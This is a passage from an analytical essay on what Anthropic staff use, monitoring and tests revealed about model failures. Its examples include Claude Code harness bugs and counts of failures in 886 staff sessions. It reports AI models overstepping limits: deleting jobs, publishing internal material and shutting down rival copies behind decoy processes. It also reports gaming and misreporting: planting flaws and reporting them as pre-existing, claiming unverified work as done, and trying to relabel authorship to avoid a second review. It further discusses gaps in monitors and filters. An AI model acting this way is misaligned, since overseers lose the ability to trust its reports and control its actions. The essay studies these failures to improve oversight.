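| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | More than 1.5 million |
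| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | More than 1.5 million |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per completion or per session. If a session contains 100 completions, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of including an attempt to get around a restriction, about 1% of sessions will include one. Testers would then need only about 300 sessions of that length for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Such a failure would look very rare in short tests and much more common in long ones, which supports Anthropic's explanation that its tests did not include enough long sessions.

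When staff asked earlier versions of the model to look for security flaws in a program, it occasionally added a flaw itself and reported it as one that was already there. It did this only to sandboxed copies, never to software in use. This dishonesty would have been particularly hard for an employee to spot, because they would have had little reason to suspect one added flaw in a list of ten. Anthropic says that monitoring found several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected.

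Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. Because monitoring found some, it must have covered more than a million sessions if that rate is a simple count. No planned test in either document was nearly that large. Most of the advantage came from combining employees, who supplied very many real tasks, with a monitor that checked far more of the results than people could have.

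Monitoring also failed to alert researchers on two occasions when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but a second filter, which focused on more dangerous behaviour, did not pass them on. Anthropic doesn't say who reported the deletions, but it was probably the people whose jobs were deleted, since they could hardly have failed to notice.

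Some filtering was unavoidable. The monitor that read prompts eventually flagged about 1% of traffic, and the second filter removed about 95% of those flags. A million exchanges would therefore leave 500 cases, and another program chose about 30 cases a week to show to a researcher. Microsoft had overlooked reports of deleted files in a similar way because it relied on votes. Anthropic ranked cases by danger instead of popularity, which is better, but a serious accident could still rank too low for a researcher to see it.

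Anthropic tested the monitor on seven staff sessions already known to contain reckless behaviour or security risks. An early version caught six and a later one caught five. Anthropic says that such incidents often came to light independently of the monitor, so people evidently found many of them. It does not say how many of the few dozen significant incidents were found by the monitor, by people or by both. Without knowing the overlap, we can't estimate how many incidents both missed.

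Monitoring also catches failures only in the sessions it covers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. For sessions like those, a developer has to rely on what its employees happen to notice.

### How the incidents changed training

Anthropic responded during the model's training by adding exercises that tempted it to give itself more access, delete things while tidying up, do damage while working around an obstacle, or do more than the user had asked. Anthropic penalised the model for doing any of these. Some exercises began at a point where the model had apparently already misbehaved, and rewarded it for admitting the problem and not making it worse. None of the new exercises rewarded the model for finishing the task, because that might have taught it to misbehave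 less visibly.

Anthropic did not copy the staff sessions into these exercises, so if later versions behaved better in similar work, they had learned something more general than how to avoid a few particular mistakes. The company also keeps its tests separate from training. Researchers turn an incident from staff use into a simple test that recreates the problem, and they use that test to compare possible fixes. They then train the model on different material, never directly against the audits or the monitoring, which reduces the risk that the model merely learns to pass the test.

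The final version seems to have been better. Monitoring found no clear cover-ups or dishonesty in it, though it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. But finding no cases is strong evidence only if there were many sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many there were. By the 3/p rule in reverse, a failure that does not appear in n sessions could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. If staff had used the final version in 300,000 sessions without a cover-up, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, ten times the limit Anthropic gives for the earlier versions.

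The improvement did not solve the problem for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the successor it released in June, says that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal.

### Whether better tests would have been enough

One objection is that this case shows only that Anthropic's tests were poor. The objection has some merit, because the failures were not hard to imagine. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it already had more than 100 coding tasks that measured, among other things, whether a model avoided destructive actions. The model had also been seen giving itself more access during training.

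Within six weeks of giving staff the model, the company had built a new test for reckless behaviour. It puts the model partway through a task that is difficult to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. The final version of the model took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs. A thoughtful tester could have written this test in January without any staff sessions, and it might well have revealed in advance that the model would shut down colleagues' work.

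Other improvements did depend on staff use. Anthropic added scenarios to the behavioural audit, each continuing a real session in which a model had behaved badly. In another new test, a model chooses the next step in a recorded Claude Code session that has been cut off just before a destructive action. The final version was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in this test, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic had used.

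Tests made from old failures are also biased, as Anthropic acknowledges. A new model that was just as reckless, but in different situations, would look safer than it was. Suppose staff find that a model deletes files when a disk is full, and the developer builds 50 tests around full disks. The next model may pass all 50 and still delete files when it loses its network connection. The developer would discover this only through new staff sessions or by happening to test for it.

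The strongest reply to the sceptic is that the existing tests measured the model's tendencies correctly. On every assessment that isolated those tendencies, all the versions that Anthropic used appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6. The danger came mostly from the model's greater abilities and the work people gave it. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

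In a hypothetical example, an old model causes an incident once in 10,000 sessions and a new one once in 20,000. Staff who run 100,000 sessions with the old model can expect 10 incidents. If they like the new model so much that they run 400,000 sessions with it, they can expect 20, and each may do more damage because the new model has more access. A perfect test of the new model's tendencies would show that it was twice as safe per session. To predict the 20 incidents, testers would also have to predict how their colleagues would use the model, which is very hard before those colleagues have tried it.

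So better tests would probably have found some of these failures, most likely the destructive ones. I doubt they would have found the public posting of internal material as easily. That failure arose from an ordinary request on a computer with access to real public websites, which a safely isolated test computer lacks. Anthropic says it has improved its tests somewhat, but that fully evaluating this kind of behaviour outside real use "remains challenging".

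Finding failures through staff use also caused harm. When NT crashed on a programmer's desk, the team usually lost some time. During staff use at Anthropic, the model put internal material on a public website and stopped expensive evaluations belonging to people who had not asked it for anything. The company could restart the evaluations, but it could not be sure that nobody had copied the material.

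Staff use would have missed some failures too. In an exercise to test its audits, Anthropic trained a model to insert faults into code only after the model had worked through several sessions sharing a memory file. The behavioural audit did not detect the problem. Anthropic says its employees' work at the time would not have triggered the behaviour either, because they did not use models in that way. The monitor could recognise the faults when they occurred, but someone would first have had to give the model work that triggered them.

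## Staff on a different version: the Claude Code faults of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's employees found serious failures in Mythos Preview in early 2026, but at the same time missed a decline in the quality of Claude Code, the harness many of them used every day. Customers were complaining by early March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness, and reports that at first "neither our internal usage nor evals" reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

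| Change | In effect | What evaluations showed | What staff use showed | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting | Not stated | Customers |
| Caching fault | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing | Nothing | Customers |
| Limit on answer length | 16 to 20 April | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop | Nothing in several weeks | Anthropic, with a broader evaluation |

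### The lower default effort

Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. In February Anthropic set the default to high for Opus 4.6. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March the company changed the default to medium. Customers soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, so the company raised the default again on 7 April.

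The evaluations had detected this drop before release, but Anthropic misjudged how much customers would mind it. Employees might have corrected that judgement, since many of them do the same kind of work as customers, but Anthropic does not say what they thought of medium effort or how many of them used it. An employee who knew about the setting could have changed it back on the first day.

### How the caching fault worked

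With each user message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, including the reasoning behind the model's earlier edits. Reprocessing it all would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic caches a processed copy. In a Hacker News discussion that mfiguiere started, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that normally only the newest message needs processing. But if the user leaves the session for more than an hour, the cached copy expires and the model has to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives Cherny's extreme example, a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), where one new message could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

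On 26 March Anthropic tried to make these returns cheaper. When a user came back after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it discard reasoning on every turn until the session ended.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code at 9am why a shop's software charges some customers twice. The model reads the code and concludes that the cause is a feature that retries slow payments. It also decides not to change one file, because the accounts department's software depends on it. It starts the repair, and the programmer goes to a meeting.

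1. At 10.30 the programmer returns and asks the model to continue. Claude Code discards the older reasoning, as Anthropic intended. The model can still see its edits but has lost some of its reasons for them, so it works those out again.
2. At 10.35 the programmer asks for a test of the repair. The model should now have all its reasoning since 10.30, but Claude Code keeps only the most recent block.
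3. At 10.40 the programmer adds a request while the test is still running. This starts a new turn, so the model loses even its reasoning about the step it is in the middle of. It may now edit the file it had decided to leave alone.

Nothing crashed, but users described the model as forgetful and repetitive. The change was meant to save tokens but probably wasted them, because discarding reasoning meant that the conversation no longer matched the cached copy and the model had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints about allowances running out too quickly.

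The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding. Some people routinely leave sessions for over an hour, although Anthropic calls this a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in sessions like these than in new ones. Many of Anthropic's programmers probably also left sessions for over an hour during those 15 days, since they too break for lunch and meetings.

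Two unrelated experiments better explain why staff didn't notice the fault. One ran only inside the company and concerned how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic says this display change is why it missed the fault even when testing the version customers had.

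Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the related code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic only released Opus 4.7 to customers three weeks after the fault appeared.

### The limit on answer length

Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, it also added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a decline.

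While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and tested the results more broadly than before. In one test, the length limit lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A test had found what staff missed, which is unsurprising for such a small drop. To have an 80% chance of telling two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

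n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks with each version. If the instruction cut the success rate from 70% to 67%, n would be about 3,750. An employee who gave the model 20 tasks a day would need about nine months with each version and would have to write down every result. An evaluation can also run the same tasks with and without the instruction, so that a few unusually hard ones don't distort the comparison.

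A thousand employees could do that many tasks in a day, if half of them used each version and Claude Code recorded which tasks succeeded. But that would be a planned experiment, which would not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

### What staff had that customers did not

According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic accidentally published a file on 30 March that let outsiders reconstruct Claude Code's source code, and the company confirmed the leak. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, by zhanghandong, describes instructions in the code that Anthropic included in staff versions and removed from public ones. One told the model to report failed tests honestly and not to imply that it had run checks it had skipped. A programmer's note beside it gave a false-claim rate of 29 to 30% for a model codenamed Capybara v8, compared with 16.7% for an earlier one. Another instruction told the model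 to speak up if the user's request was based on a mistake.

According to the notes, Anthropic planned to give customers some of these instructions once an A/B test had shown that they worked. This is a sensible way to test a fix, but in the meantime only staff have it. If the honesty instruction halved the number of false claims, for example, employees would see half as many as customers did, and the company could easily underestimate the problem.

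How much this affected customers is somewhat uncertain because the codename Capybara could refer to different models. zhanghandong takes it to be part of the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series. If it was instead a model that only staff had at the time, customers may not have needed the instructions, but the products staff and customers used would have differed even more.

Staff probably had the length limit before customers did. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, by aaronmedina-dev, describes numerical length limits in internal versions, where they had reduced output by about 1.2%. But employees may not have felt the full effect. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and the staff prompt contained different instructions.

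InfoQ goes further, saying staff missed all three problems because they used different builds. Anthropic's account doesn't support this for the lower effort setting. For the caching fault, Anthropic names the two experiments as the obstacles.

### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed outside evidence of the decline comes from one developer's Claude Code logs. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub and Ben Vanik analysed the data. The resulting report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), found that the number of files the model read for each edit fell from 6.6 in the two weeks from 30 January to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits made to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

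This supports the customers who said that something was wrong, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's dates very well. Most of the fall came before any of the three changes:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching fault |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

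The data ends on 1 April, more than two weeks before the length limit.

The audit has serious limits. It covers four projects, the developer had lost most of the January logs, and Claude wrote the report. In March the developer also went from running one to three sessions at once to between five and ten or more, across more projects, which could have changed how the model worked. The most striking figure, 173 attempts by the model to stop early or avoid responsibility after 8 March and none before, comes from a script that the developer wrote in response to such incidents, so earlier attempts may simply not have been counted.

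Anthropic's account may also leave out a fault. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said he had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions all ran at high effort, and that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and said his team was investigating with the model team. If he was right, part of the problem was in the model, and staff who used the same model should have encountered it too.

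Despite its limits, the audit shows how a company could detect a quiet decline in a model from its own staff's use. A drop of more than half in the number of files the model reads per edit can be measured even if nobody feels that the model has become careless. Anthropic could have computed that figure every week from employees' sessions.

### The server faults of August 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem the previous summer, but those faults were in its servers, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025).

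From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model by mistake to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague had none.

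In late August a configuration error made the model on other servers occasionally pick very unlikely words, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround from December 2024, which exposed an old fault in the compiler that translates the company's code for Google's TPU chips. A model picks each word from a list of the most likely candidates, and the servers drew up this list with a fast, approximate method that sometimes left out the most likely word. A model completing "The capital of France is" might rate "Paris" far above every other word and still be unable to choose it. The fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

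Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It may write one wrong word in a program, see the error message, correct the word and still pass the test. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most customers' conversations. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. In its notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

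Differences between staff and customers helped to hide the caching fault in 2026. The server faults in 2025 were hard to see mainly because they occurred so irregularly. An employee whose requests went to the same servers as customers' in early August would have got a misrouted answer about once in 125 requests, with little reason to think it was more than an ordinary poor answer. Installing the public version of Claude Code would not have made the faults easier to notice. In both years, though, several faults overlapped and produced contradictory complaints, which at first looked like the usual variation in customer feedback.

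After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live servers. This may be why it could say quickly in 2026 that the servers were working properly. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticised the company for relying on evaluations when it apparently lacked unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism was fair for the compiler fault, although the caching fault later passed unit tests as well.

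### Putting staff on the public version

Unlike the NT team, Anthropic's staff did not all use the same build. After the April 2026 faults, the company promised to have a larger share of them use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to introduce any change that might make the model less capable with a soak period and a gradual rollout.

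OpenAI had already tried the first of these measures with Codex, its coding tool. In October 2025 customers were saying that Codex had got worse, but Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the Codex team had seen no immediate evidence of this in its own use. The company moved all its employees to the setup that customers had. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on part of a product for only some people. Over the following week the team found several small problems, including a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The evidence came mainly from customers' feedback, evaluations and usage data.

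One fault remained after the investigation. From 1 October, the public version of Codex deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their mathematical libraries, so on some computers those programs switched without warning to much slower ones. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch (2026) describes tracing the cause and reporting it on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the fault appeared. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. OpenAI merged a repair the next day and thanked the developer in its release notes. Only certain computer setups triggered the fault, so an employee could have used the same version of Codex as customers and never seen it.

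A further weakness of Anthropic's remedy is that the message-queuing experiment ran on the company's servers, so an employee who installed the public build might still have been part of it. To see what customers see, staff need the same server settings as well as the same program. OpenAI's approach was closer to this.

There is some evidence that Anthropic kept its promises. In a July interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that a designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt and that each model now has its own prompt. The team was also building evaluations for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for its automated reviewer. Wu admitted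 that they still lacked "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt would improve results. Neither mentioned soak periods or the share of staff on the public build.

They did say that employees still get new features first. Staff had auto mode from January 2026, and customers first got it on 24 March. This mode decides whether the model may take an action without asking the user. An employee who tries a feature two months early isn't using exactly what customers have, so a company needs some staff on each version. Anthropic releases a feature only if enough employees keep using it. This should remove features that nobody wants, but it would be a poor way to catch something like the caching fault, which made Claude Code worse without stopping people from using it.

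### Faults in the model, the harness and the servers

Customers can rarely tell which part of a product has failed. The Decoder observes that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often the tools or infrastructure around it. Willison concluded the same about the April faults, though Cherny's five transcripts suggest that the model may have contributed.

Staff should find obvious faults in the model most easily, because the model is the part of Claude Code most likely to be the same for them and for customers. A model that deletes files to get around an obstacle can do so in any version of Claude Code. Mythos Preview's worst failures appeared in employees' work even though their harness differed from the public one. Extra instructions in the staff version can still hide some faults, such as false claims about tests.

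Harness faults should also be easy to find, because a harness is ordinary software and often fails the same way under the same conditions. If the caching fault had been active in staff sessions and had produced an error message, someone at Anthropic would probably have reported it within a day. But companies also use the harness to try out new features on their staff, so the staff and public versions are most likely to differ there.

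Server faults are the hardest for staff to find. Whether an employee encounters one can depend on which machine answers, and a bad answer looks much like the ordinary mistakes every model makes. Continuous tests of the live servers are better suited to finding these faults, because a program can send the same thousand questions to every group of machines and compare the answers.

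## Counting failures in staff sessions, June to November 2026

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview described a few dozen serious incidents but did not show how often ordinary staff work went wrong. In June 2026 the company published failure counts for a later model, which it released to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and hacking. In the system card for the pair, Anthropic reports on a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff.

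### The 886 sessions

Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts with two screening prompts. The first was for finding issues that were unambiguously problems and seemed fixable. The second was for finding mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that colleagues would find surprising or troubling. Anthropic grouped similar issues into clusters and published one example from each of five clusters, with the cluster's size. It chose examples that were severe, representative and easy to understand, and it favoured engineering because so much AI research depends on it.

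| Failure | Sessions out of 886 | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | 3.4 to 6.2% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% | 1.1 to 2.9% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% | 0.5 to 1.9% |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% | 0.2 to 1.2% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1 to 1.0% |

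Anthropic gives only the counts. The ranges come from the standard Wilson formula and assume that the company picked the sessions at random, which it doesn't state. With only 886 sessions, the estimates for the rarer failures are imprecise. The true rate of invented details could be as low as a third of the observed rate or as high as three times that rate. A sample as large as the one Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI, roughly 120,000 staff coding sessions, would estimate a rate of 0.3% to within about 0.03 percentage points.

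The five clusters contain 73 cases, so at most 8.2% of the sessions had one of these failures. The share with any failure could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it left out other clusters.

### A release reported as healthy

An employee had just switched on a change to Anthropic's live service and asked Claude to watch for trouble. The change affected classifiers, programs that sort requests, for example to catch dangerous ones. About six minutes later, Claude reported that everything looked healthy and there were no errors. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off.

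Claude had been searching the logs for one particular error while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names. Once the problem was clear, Claude estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests, but the real figure was around a million. The estimate was too low because Claude had been counting a line the system logs when a request finishes normally, and many of the affected requests never finished.

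Claude then attributed a third type of error to the same incident. The employee thought this was odd and asked whether Claude was sure. But the alert for that error had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live. A subagent (a second copy of Claude that the first had sent to gather information) had reported the alert, and Claude had passed the report on without comparing the times. Claude admitted that this was the third time in the review that the employee's doubts had exposed a real mistake.

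A coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified would miss this because it relies on tests that somebody has already written. Here nobody had listed the errors that mattered, and working out that list was the hard part of the job.

### An attempt to avoid a second review

In another session, an employee asked Claude to get some urgent code changes merged into the company's shared code. One of the changes needed approval from two people instead of one because an AI agent had written it.

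In an earlier session, Claude had left itself a note to always record the employee as the author, and it now planned to do so. It also worked out that a bot account had opened the request, so once the employee was listed as the author, the employee could approve the change alone. The code's only reviewer would then have been its supposed author. A permission check blocked the relabelling, and Claude left that step for the employee and went on with other work.

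The note makes this example harder to reproduce in a test. Claude uses notes to carry lessons from one session to the next, and this one contained a way around a safety rule. In a test that starts with an empty memory, Claude would not have the note and might well respect the rule.

### What people noticed and what the screening added

In three of the five published examples, the employee caught the mistake. One was the person watching the release. Another ran a revenue report that Claude had called "verified end-to-end", and it failed immediately. The third asked whether Claude had any proof of a security flaw it had described, and Claude found that it had never run the test. These failures could therefore be discovered without the screening. The screening mainly added the count, because an employee who corrects Claude and carries on working doesn't usually record how many other sessions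 went well.

The screening may also have missed some failures. Anthropic describes four further sessions, which it selected as typical because a grader had scored the value of their work near the median. It considers most of them largely successful. In one, Claude overwrote a change that a parallel session had made, then said that a run had verified its code, although the run came before the latest edits. This closely resembles the 16 cases of falsely verified work. If such claims occurred in only 1.8% of sessions, four randomly chosen sessions would have about a 7% chance of including one. Four sessions are too few to be conclusive, and the screeners may have considered this case too minor to count, but it suggests that the published rates are somewhat too low.

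The counts also help to interpret the rates from offline monitoring. Monitoring found Mythos 5 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, while Claude worked around a block in about 1% of the 886 sessions. As with Mythos Preview, long sessions could explain the difference, since each contains many completions. The transcript of the faulty release runs to at least 482 turns. The screening may also have counted milder cases. The rate per session is more useful to a company deciding how much to supervise the model. If 1,000 employees each ran five sessions a day, a rate of 1% would mean 50 attempts a day to get round a block.

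### Why Anthropic gave staff experience more weight than benchmarks

Anthropic collected these examples to help it decide whether the model could replace its researchers. Under its safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that a model was well below this threshold.

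Those tasks could show that a model was unable to do a researcher's job, but not that it was able to. By June, Mythos 5 had passed all but one. One of the tasks it passed was to speed up a small, heavily used piece of code. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it about 431 times as fast. The task it failed was writing a compiler for a new programming language, where it passed 85.3% of the hardest tests and the threshold was 90%. Results like these are very informative about progress, but they no longer showed that the model fell short of a researcher.

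The tasks also had faults. In one, the model speeds up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that it had been running this task on whatever type of processor was available, which changed the scores. When it repeated the runs on a single type, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times.

Anthropic therefore gave the most weight to the experience of its staff, who had used Mythos 5 extensively before release. The model did not seem close to able to replace them, especially senior staff. Two other measures supported this conclusion. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was rising at about the same rate as before, and its internal measures showed that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress.

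METR had the same difficulty with tests. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR said it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR's view agrees with that of Anthropic's staff but isn't fully independent, because Anthropic had given METR some additional evidence.

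### How good a judge the company and its staff are

Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because if it found that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for a more dangerous model. Outsiders can't check the judgement because they can't read the 886 transcripts.

Employees' sincere impressions can also be wrong. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, the average answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and METR suspects that the staff overestimated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended more detailed answer options and cited its own research on how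 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

This bias probably makes the June conclusion somewhat more credible, because people who overestimate how much a model helps them are unlikely to overlook that it could do their whole job. But a senior researcher may not want to believe that a model could replace senior researchers, which would bias the answer in the opposite direction.

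Another weakness of the counts is that Claude screened the sessions, and some models grade the work of related models more leniently. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1, released in September, graded transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say which model screened the 886 sessions, or how often people agreed with it. A screener can also miss an error that only someone who knows the project would recognise. For example, in the case of the faulty release, Claude's first report was consistent with the logs it had searched.

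The counts may also leave out some failures, because the screening prompts are about mistakes and a model can fall short of a researcher without making any. Suppose an employee asks Claude to test an idea that an experienced scientist would have abandoned. Claude could write good code, run the experiment properly and report it honestly, and the screeners would probably find nothing wrong. Employees also tend to give the model work they expect it to do well, so the sample includes relatively few of the tasks it can't do.

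Finally, the 4.6% rate can't show by itself that Claude is worse than a person, because engineers also state guesses as facts and nobody has screened 886 days of their work with the same prompts. The details of the examples are more persuasive. In several of them, a check of a minute or two would have revealed the mistake, and a colleague who repeatedly skipped such checks would soon lose people's trust. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right in June, but it depends more on its staff's general experience than on the numbers.

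Anthropic has sometimes published criticism of its own reports, which makes the reports more credible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing these problems.

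### Pilot feedback that was not "fully novel"

The same system card also contains evidence against the value of staff use. Anthropic collected informal comments on the model's behaviour from employees and outsiders with early access. It concluded that none were "fully novel" compared with past models and that none meaningfully contradicted its planned evaluations. Just two months earlier, however, it had admitted that the worst problems with Mythos Preview had emerged through staff use.

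People had complained that the model stopped complex tasks before finishing them, that its writing was dense, and that it occasionally treated something risky as approved when the user had not approved it. They also said that earlier versions broke explicit rules. Some of these complaints did not match Anthropic's measurements.

One explanation is that the tests had caught up with staff use in finding failures. The automated behavioural audit ran about 2,300 sessions on Mythos Preview and about 2,900 on Mythos 5, the latter based on some 1,450 scenarios. The tester could use copies of Anthropic's own code, and 86 of the scenarios started from real sessions that had offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. The audit also scored false claims of finished work, the failure that the screening found in 16 staff sessions.

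Another explanation is that staff had stopped being surprised. Someone who has worked with Mythos Preview for three months knows that Claude sometimes calls untested code verified, and may test it again without telling anyone. The screener doesn't get used to failures in this way. Some evidence supports this explanation. Unverified guesses were the largest cluster in the 886 sessions, and false reports of finished work the next largest, but neither appears as such among the main themes in people's comments.

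Anthropic's wording also leaves the question open, because it compares the comments with past models, and tests can miss a failure that is familiar from a previous model. To learn whether tests now find the failures that staff find, Anthropic would have to record what it predicted from its tests before giving staff the model, then compare those predictions with what went wrong.

Monitoring found one kind of behaviour that doesn't appear in the comments. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving mathematical problems, and some of them accidentally shared a folder and a limited allowance of requests. They shut down each other's processes to free up resources. Some gave their own processes misleading names or started decoys so that the others wouldn't shut them down. Anthropic saw this only once, and it may have happened in an evaluation rather than ordinary staff work, since the monitoring covers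 both. But it happened because of a setup mistake that test writers are unlikely to make on purpose.

### Overconfidence in Opus 5

Better evidence that tests had not fully caught up came in July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic again reported that none of the pilot feedback was fully novel. Employees complained most that the model made confident, unsupported claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and then retracted them theatrically. They also found it condescending, especially in early versions, and the behavioural audit detected a slight change in the same direction.

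Before publishing, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft understated the problem of overconfident claims, which internal measurements suggested had become more common in pilot use. Anthropic revised the text and said it planned new ways to measure overconfidence. Its existing evaluation for overconfidence was apparently not good enough.

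Mythos 5 also pointed out that Opus 5 could pass on claims from its subagents without checking them, and that the audit covered few situations with several agents. Passing on unchecked claims was how Claude had come to blame the wrong alert in the June example. Staff sessions had therefore revealed this failure by June at the latest, but the audit still had little coverage of it in July. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that coverage of multi-agent work and very long tasks was relatively thin.

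### How the method changed after June

Staff experience remained the most important reason for Anthropic's judgement that its models couldn't replace its researchers, but the company published less of the evidence. The July card has no sample of sessions, but it adds that Opus 5 hadn't caused a sudden change in how much employees relied on AI. Anthropic argues that they would have used it more if it had been much better at their work. This measure has the advantage of recording what people do rather than what they say, though habits can take weeks to change.

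For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again reviewed staff sessions but gave no counts or quotations. It reports that the model still stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. It also reports that reckless actions had become less common, and that the largest related cluster involved Claude destroying its own work. Without counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate of unverified guesses had risen or fallen from 4.6%. The September card also dropped the section on informal comments that the June and July cards had included.

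Anthropic attributes the fall in reckless actions partly to better alignment and partly to stronger controls on what the model could do inside the company. Counts of failures in staff sessions can change for reasons other than the model's behavior. If the company blocks destructive commands in August, the September count will fall even if the model hasn't changed. The tasks change too, because employees give a model harder work as they come to trust it.

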